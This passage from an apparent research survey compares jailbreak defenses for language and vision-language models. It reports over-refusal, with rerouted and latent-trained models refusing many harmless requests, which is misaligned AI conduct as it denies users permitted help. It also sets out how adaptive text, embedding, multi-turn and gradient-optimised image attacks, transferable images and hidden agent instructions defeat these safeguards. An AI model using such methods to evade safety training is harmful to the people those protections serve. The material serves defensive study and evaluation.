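Their explanation also fits rerouting poorly. They group it with defenses that train on a fixed set of attacks, which they expect to fail against new attacks, but rerouting does not train on attacks. They think adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimizes an attack at every step, and then only against the kinds of attack it includes. CAT, latent adversarial training and SafeMLLM all work this way, so rerouting's failure does not show that these methods would also fail.

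There is less evidence on those methods. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports tests of latent adversarial training with and without a target. GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to either version, whereas an adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of requests to the untargeted version and 30% to the targeted one. These figures come from developers of a competing defense, who had little incentive to optimize latent training. Even so, they match the pattern for CAT in the *MixAT* tests, where resistance to GCG did not extend to attacks that rewrite the request.

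### People with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers the access of an ordinary user. The testers could hold a conversation and choose one of three temperature settings, but they could not see the model's internals or write the beginning of its answers. They tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers attempted each request separately, with 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all agreed that it was.

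All four defended models were based on Llama-3-8B. One was the rerouted model, and another was trained with the targeted latent attacks of Sheshadri and colleagues. The third used DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth was Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers. In the automated column, a request counts as broken if any of six attacks succeeded. Cygnet's figure in that column instead comes from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt.

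| Model | Automated attacks (%) | Human testers (%) | Minutes per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

The human success rates are probably slight underestimates, because GPT-4o rejected more than a tenth of the attacks that people had approved for the first two models. The automated tests were also misleading about which defense was stronger. Cygnet had resisted every automated text attack, yet the human testers broke it more often than they broke the openly available rerouted model.

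Nearly 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, so conversing with the model probably helped. But the testers could also make several attempts and invent new approaches, and Li, Han and colleagues did not test them with only one message per request. They also didn't have people attack the ordinary Llama-3-8B, so the rates do not show how much either training method helped. One tester thought the latent version was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama-3, while another called it one of the most challenging models.

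Several testers noticed that particular words made the rerouted model produce nonsense, but that requests on the same topic often bypassed the defense when worded differently. If they are right, the training made the defense depend partly on vocabulary, whereas Zou and colleagues' argument requires harmful content to produce similar activations however the attacker words it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It tested whether instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads could take control of the agent, and participants defeated every challenge. The contest did not include rerouting among its defenses, so the results are not evidence against it.

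### Tests on vision-language models

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) independently tested rerouting with images in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They applied it to Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that converts images into discrete tokens and processes them together with text tokens. They rerouted the model using only text, then optimized images directly against the rerouted model.

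The conversion into tokens blocks gradients, so the attack uses a small network trained to approximate it. One version of the network produces a mixture of image tokens, and the other produces embeddings directly. The attacker had the weights, could change pixels without limit and took 500 steps. The table gives success rates, in percent, on 80 requests from JailbreakBench. The universal image and the refusal direction were each prepared using 20 other requests.

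| Attack | Ordinary Chameleon | Rerouted Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| One image per request, token mixture | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| One image per request, direct embeddings | 70.0 | 3.8 |
| Universal image, direct embeddings | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| GCG, one string per request | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 81.3 | 5.0 |

Two language models judged the answers. Rerouted models often produce strings of symbols, which the judges sometimes wrongly labeled harmful, so Rando and colleagues excluded any answer with more than 15 special characters.

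These results are encouraging because text-only training protected against image attacks. Zou and colleagues couldn't show this with LLaVA-NeXT because they trained it on both text and images. However, Chameleon learned images and text together from the start, so the effect might be weaker in LLaVA-style models, which didn't.

The image attacks were not adaptive, since they aimed for a compliant opening, as in the LLaVA-NeXT test. But the test also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The researchers left the tokenizer approximation in place when they measured success, so the model received vectors that its real tokenizer would not have produced. When they restored the tokenizer in the ordinary model, success fell from 71.3% to 47.5% for the token mixture and from 70.0% to zero for direct embeddings. The direct-embedding attack therefore resembles an embedding-space attack more than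 an image that a user could upload.

Only SafeMLLM's developers, Yin and colleagues, have tested it. They assumed that attackers would have the trained weights, but they ran existing attacks without adapting the objectives or settings to SafeMLLM. ImgJP, for instance, is designed to make the model begin its answer compliantly, much like the attack used in SafeMLLM's training. An attack optimized for the complete harmful answer would test whether the protection extends beyond attacks that target the opening.

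ImgJP's 100 steps may also have been too few. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that images optimized against each of 30 models jailbroke that model within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received ordinary safety training. However, none of these models had been trained against embedding attacks.

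### What access an attacker has

Defenders can reply that embedding attacks need access no ordinary user has. Schwinn and Geisler agree that such attacks are unrealistically strong for testing closed models, and consider them mainly relevant to models with public weights. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) makes the same objection to gradient-based image attacks, because closed services hide their weights and may re-encode or filter images before they reach the model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* defends full-access attacks as a way to measure the worst case.

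The defenders' reply fails for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can change its embeddings. But that person could instead train the model further on unsafe data, which restored harmful behavior in RepBend models when Yousefpour and colleagues tried it. For many of the models in these experiments, the attacker could also just download the original, undefended version. Resistance to embedding attacks therefore has limited value against a capable person who wants harmful text from their own copy.

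An attacker has less control when someone else operates the open-weight model. For example, an attacker might put an altered picture on a web page that a company's AI agent will read. The attacker can compute gradients on a downloaded copy of the model, but can change only the pixels that reach the company's model. Robustness to pixel attacks therefore matters here even if an unlimited embedding attack would always succeed. It must also cover attacks meant to cause a harmful action instead of a harmful answer, such as hidden instructions to an agent.

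Attackers of a closed service cannot submit their own embeddings, so the 100% success rate of Schwinn and Geisler does not measure the danger there. The human tests do measure it, because they needed only a chat window, and the 70.4% success rate on Cygnet was for a closed model. The text attack of Nasr and colleagues measures it less directly, because its scoring used the model's output probabilities, which some services do not reveal. However, an attacker might manage with a score based only on the answers.

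Zou and colleagues found that a monitor could detect from the model's activations when a circuit breaker had triggered, so a service could stop the answer and show a refusal. Cygnet's chat interface ended the conversation at that point. This did not prevent most of the successful attacks, because they came before a circuit breaker triggered. Testers succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests this way, and on another 17 by continuing through the API after a circuit breaker triggered. Limiting the number of attempts might help more, since neither the testers nor the learning attack had a strict limit on messages.

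*Con Instruction* (2025) describes an attack that requires access only to a model's encoders. The attacker makes images or audio clips whose embeddings are close to those of harmful instructions. The attack is difficult to apply directly to commercial models, but if a service used a public encoder without changes, attackers would have access to that encoder even if the language model were hidden.

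### Whether attacks transfer between models

Hiding a model's weights protects it less if an attacker can optimize an image on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers often transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether universal image jailbreaks also transfer, using more than 40 open vision-language models with different encoders, language models and training data. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were.

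An image optimized on one model did not work on another, even when the two shared an encoder or a language model, unless the models were very similar, and then it transferred only partially. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. In a test of similar models, four started from identical weights and three of them were trained on additional data. An image that scored about 87.5% on the model without the additional data raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data weakened transfer, and attacks did not transfer at all to a model with an extra training stage for its projector. An image optimized against eight models very similar to the target often worked almost as well on the target as on those eight.

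This suggests a particular risk for defended models that start from public ones. For instance, an attacker could optimize an image on the original LLaVA and then use it against a secretly fine-tuned version. Adversarial training might prevent this, since it changes the behavior that the image exploits, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failures by distinguishing between attacks on inputs and attacks on representations, such as embeddings and hidden activations. Their mathematical example has two networks that always give the same output:

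1. The first network computes the vector φ(*x*) from an input *x* and outputs *w* · φ(*x*).
2. The second uses a rotated version of the vector, *Q*<sup>−1</sup>φ(*x*), and rotates its output weights to match. The two rotations cancel.
3. A change to *x* affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.
4. A change δ to the vector moves the first output by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · *Q*δ. These differ unless the rotation happens to preserve the effect of δ.

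If *Q* is random and each vector has *H* numbers, the best attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second output as to raise it. The average size of its effect on the second network, relative to the first, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For the 4,096 numbers in each embedding of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this is about 1.2%.

Experiments support the basic prediction. Gupta and colleagues optimized 80 embeddings to jailbreak one language model and inserted them into others of the same width. The embeddings rarely had any effect on the other models, though they were also unreliable on the original. But they transferred well among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose activations had cosine similarities above 0.9. The similarities were below 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently.

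For vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues optimized text strings against pairs of models and tested each string on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language model. Image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between similar models. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to the representation, since each projector gives the language model different vectors for the same picture. The attack did transfer when they skipped the encoder and projector and optimized the image embeddings directly.

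This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics does not establish it. The models share pixel inputs, so a pixel attack would transfer perfectly in the two-network example. The explanation for images depends instead on the measured differences between projectors.

Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that transferable images were impossible, and more recent work suggests that the earlier attacks failed to transfer partly because of how the images were optimized. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces UltraBreak, which produces images that work across both requests and models. It attributes the earlier failures to an optimization goal that fitted the image too closely to one model, and instead uses a smoother goal that rewards answers with the right meaning. Hiding a model's weights is therefore not a reliable defense against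 image jailbreaks.

### Results by type of attack

The next table gives attack success rates in percent. The rates come from different models, judges and counting rules, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. "Known" refers to published tests, and "developers" means the results come from the people who built the defense.

| Attack | Text-only models | Vision-language models with rerouting | Vision-language models with embedding or latent training |
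|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Not applicable | LLaVA-NeXT: 14.3 (developers); Chameleon: 0–10 (Rando and colleagues) | SafeMLLM: 0–6 (developers); latent ADPO: 2 (developers) |
| Embeddings, no limit | Rerouting: 100 (Schwinn and Geisler) | None known | None known |
| Text, adaptive or standard | Rerouting: 100 (Nasr and colleagues); latent training: 30–75 (rival developers) | Chameleon: 10 with GCG (Rando and colleagues) | SafeMLLM: 0–1 with GCG and AutoDAN (developers) |
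| Multi-turn, by people | Rerouting: 51.7; latent training: 75.4 (Li, Han and colleagues) | None known | None known |
| Images with harmful text or meaning | Not applicable | No separate result known | SafeMLLM: 0–0.6 (developers) |

None of the vision-language results comes from an attack designed to defeat the specific defense. The low rates in the last two columns are therefore best compared with those of text-only models before adaptive testing, when rerouted Llama-3 also appeared to resist almost every attack.

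The lack of multi-turn tests matters more than the lack of embedding-space tests. An unlimited embedding attack would very probably succeed on SafeMLLM or a rerouted LLaVA, as it has on text models, so a useful test would have to measure the smallest change that works. The outcome of a multi-turn test is harder to predict. An attacker could spread a request over several images and messages that each look harmless, and SafeMLLM's training contains only single requests. Such a test would need only an ordinary user's access.

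## Measurements of cost

These defenses can make a model refuse harmless requests or lose ability, and some take far more computation than ordinary training. Developers usually measure these drawbacks themselves, with tests they chose. Other researchers have tested some of the released models and often found larger losses, but most of them were promoting their own defenses.

### Tests for over-refusal

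*OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as failing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Everyday questions rarely reveal it, so tests like *XSTest* (2023) use safe questions that sound dangerous, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts. A language model writes harmful prompts and rewrites them to be harmless but still sound toxic, and other models filter the results. Borderline prompts also deserve an answer, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

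*MOSSBench* (2024) tests vision-language models on 300 harmless requests, each paired with an image. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the images can make a model refuse, and the pairs cover exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. No MOSSBench results are known for models trained with latent attacks or rerouting, so the measurements below all come from text models.

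The results also depend on the scoring method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harmfulness judge would miss over-refusal because it would correctly label the refusal of a harmless question "safe". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* scores come from searching for refusal phrases. This method agrees closely with human judgments on XSTest, but it would count a rerouted model's nonsense as help.

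### Results for released models

MixAT tested several released models. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model answered and its scores on three ability tests. "Simple requests" are 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful requests in HarmBench. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

| Model | Version | Simple requests | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
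|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 56.1 | 80.1 | 50.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 97.5 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 78.2 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 100.0 | 98.0 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent training | 100.0 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 73.1 | 67.3 |

The multiple-choice tests don't detect most of the damage. R2D2's MMLU score barely changed, yet the model refused two thirds of the XSTest questions. R2D2 showed this problem even on the simple requests, while the models trained on embedding or latent attacks had trouble only with questions that sound dangerous.

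Reports disagree on how often models still answer harmless requests after latent training. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their model answered 99.8% of them, and Yu and colleagues found that the released model answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest questions. The other XSTest result is 63.6%, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The teams may have used different releases, prompt formats or scoring rules.

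Estimates for rerouting differ even more. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that rerouting raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to only 6.2% on WildChat, a collection of real user requests. One of the testers later said in the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that 200 WildChat requests had given figures similar to those of Zou and colleagues. The two results can both be right, because few real requests sound dangerous, while almost all of those in OR-Bench do. WildChat is the better guide to how often an average user would notice the extra refusals, and OR-Bench to how they affect people with sensitive questions.

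The same tester found that the rerouted model refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law" and to respond to a remark about a neighbor who dealt drugs and liked guns. The tester concluded that rerouting had made the model react more to particular words. Another participant replied that this could not be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests in French and a question about putting a boss "to sleep forever". A third participant thought that some of the OR-Bench prompts were suspicious enough to refuse.

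The released rerouted models had been trained on XSTest questions, so *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training without those questions. The rerouted Llama-3-8B balanced safety and helpfulness slightly less well than the paper's own, much smaller model. The rerouted Mistral-7B often failed to answer harmless questions because it had learned to produce gibberish.

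Rerouting seems to do little harm to general ability. When Lu, Liu and colleagues rerouted Llama-3-8B themselves, its MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 79.1 to 78.5. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 59.2 to 59.8.

### How refusing everything can look like robustness

Suppose a test consists of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A answers three harmful and three harmless requests, and Model B answers 10 harmful and 95 harmless ones. Model A has the lower attack success rate, 3% against 10%, but it refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Subtracting the attack success rate from the share of harmless requests answered gives 0 percentage points for Model A and 85 for Model B.

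This difference gives both kinds of error equal weight, although most real requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of every 100,000 requests, Model B would answer 10 harmful ones and wrongly refuse 4,995 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the 10 answers could do.

Lu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make harmful answers less likely. The success rate of Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, fell from 62% to 12%, the same as with rerouting. But the model refused 58% to 85% of harmless questions in four tests, compared with 21% to 44% after rerouting. Its MMLU score rose slightly, so neither the attack test nor the ability test revealed the over-refusal.

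A test that mixes safe and unsafe cases would reveal over-refusal. MSSBench has 1,820 image-text pairs, half of them safe, and measures how often the model judges them correctly. A model that refused everything would score 50%.

### Computing saved by skipping the encoder

The saving from skipping the image encoder at each attack step is easy to estimate for a model like LLaVA-1.5, with an encoder of 0.3 billion weights, a language model of 7 billion, 576 image positions and 100 text positions. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per weight at each position:

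1. The encoder needs 2 × 0.3 billion × 576, or about 0.35 trillion operations.
2. The language model needs 2 × 7 billion × 676, or about 9.46 trillion.
3. The encoder's share of the total is 0.35 / 9.81, or 3.5%. Skipping the projector too brings the saving to nearly 4%.
4. Computing the gradient roughly doubles both amounts, so the share stays the same.

Using fewer positions reduces computation much more. SafeMLLM, with 16 free vectors and no image, has 116 positions and needs about 1.62 trillion operations, a sixth of the total for a pixel attack. This ratio roughly matches the times per round that Yin and colleagues measured.

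Their latent version, which keeps all the image positions, took 34% less time than pixel training on the smaller model and 27% less on the larger one. These savings are well above the estimated 4%, perhaps because the encoder runs less efficiently than an operation count implies or because the two programs differed in other ways. The estimate may be too low in practice.

For text, the alternative to attacking embeddings is a discrete search such as GCG, which R2D2 uses. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, making R2D2 about 490 times slower. Part of the difference comes from R2D2's batches, which were four times as large. Even so, attacking embeddings saves far more computing for text than for images, because pixel attacks can already follow a gradient.

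### How attack steps multiply training time

When training changes only LoRA adapters, a weight update takes about as much computing as one attack step. If an attack has *K* steps and the developer reuses it for *r* updates, training on the attacked examples takes about

$$1 + \frac{K}{r}$$

times as much computing as training without an attack. The table applies this formula to several methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines rerouting with latent attacks at six layers.

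| Method | Attack steps | Updates per attack | Computing multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO with a one-step attack | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Latent training with reused attacks | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| CAT | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| SafeMLLM | 40 | 1 | 41 |

These figures are upper estimates for a whole training run, because harmless examples need no attack. If half the examples were harmless and of equal length, CAT's factor would fall from 11 to 6. SafeMLLM also saves time by using short inputs. Its 41 rounds of computation on 116 positions take about as long as seven rounds on a full image and request.

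Xhonneux and colleagues confirm that ten attack steps make training take about ten times as long. Their one-step version was about as robust as the ten-step version, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Generating the attacks once, before training, would save even more time but weakens the defense. When Llama-3-8B was trained this way with MixAT, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

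They also compared training times for Zephyr-7B. The R2D2 figures come from its developers, and GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

| Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Updates | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 128 | 2,000 | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 13.3 | 760 | $20 |
| Latent training | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 1.7 | 100 | $8 |
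| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 2.1 | 300 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 16 | 300 | $80 |

By these figures, CAT uses about a tenth as many GPU-hours as R2D2, a much smaller saving than the 490-fold difference in time per update suggests. The two sets of timings are hard to reconcile. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT would finish in about 40 minutes on one A100, whereas MixAT reports that it took more than six hours on two. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, R2D2 would need 871 GPU-hours instead of 128. Differences in hardware and software may account for some of the discrepancy.

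The two MixAT runs are more directly comparable because they used the same GPU and number of updates. Adding GCG to 10% of the training samples made training almost eight times as long. Latent training had the lowest total cost because it ran for only 100 updates, even though each update took 60 seconds, compared with 25 for MixAT.

For SafeMLLM, the measured times per round imply 1.4 hours of training for the smaller LLaVA and 2.7 hours for the larger one, compared with 5.9 and 18.3 hours for pixel attacks. Yin and colleagues report a total of about four hours per model on one A100. Zou and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for rerouting on a text model. A company could easily afford any of these runs, though MixAT reports that costs rise roughly in proportion to model size. For models of this size, over-refusal is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

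### Choices that shift the balance

The perturbation budget has the most predictable effect. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different budgets and different values of β, the setting that controls how far CAPO raises the odds of a refusal. Larger budgets and smaller values of β made the model more robust but less useful. The versions ranged from highly robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original and less robust.

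A developer can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by multiplying the adapters' effect on the weights by a number λ. MixAT tested values from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused severe over-refusal. Because this method needs no further training, it can correct a model that refuses too much with little extra compute.

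The MixAT experiments also help separate the effect of embedding attacks from the effect of the rest of the training. One version was trained only on rewritten harmful requests, while MixAT also used embedding attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest questions the models answered and their MT-Bench scores.

| Model | XSTest: original | Rewrites only | MixAT | MT-Bench: original | Rewrites only | MixAT |
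|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 98.8 | 94.0 | 74.0 | 61.4 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.0 | 84.4 | 40.0 | 73.3 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2 | 71.6 | 40.4 | 85.3 | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8 | 92.0 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 70.3 |

Embedding attacks accounted for most of the over-refusal in every model except Qwen2.5-14B, where they accounted for about half. This may be because the attacks reach embeddings that no real request produces. Most of the loss on MT-Bench occurred without embedding attacks, so the training data or the fixed refusal sentence may be responsible. The embedding attacks also provided much of the protection. After Qwen2.5-32B was trained on rewrites alone, every request succeeded under at least one attack, compared with only 7.5% after MixAT.

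The choice of training data can matter as much as the attack. When Lu, Liu and colleagues added harmful multi-turn conversations to the rerouting data for Qwen2.5-7B, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 7% to 34%. Adding sensitive but harmless questions reversed this, though adding too many made multi-turn attacks succeed much more often. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about safety. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Including ambiguous harmless prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

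There is less evidence on the choice of layer. Yousefpour and colleagues got the best results for RepBend from layer 20 onward, and it made little difference which part of a layer they took the activations from. Casper and colleagues had more success with early layers, but they were training against latent attacks. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the model, and a developer has to measure over-refusal again after changing the layer.
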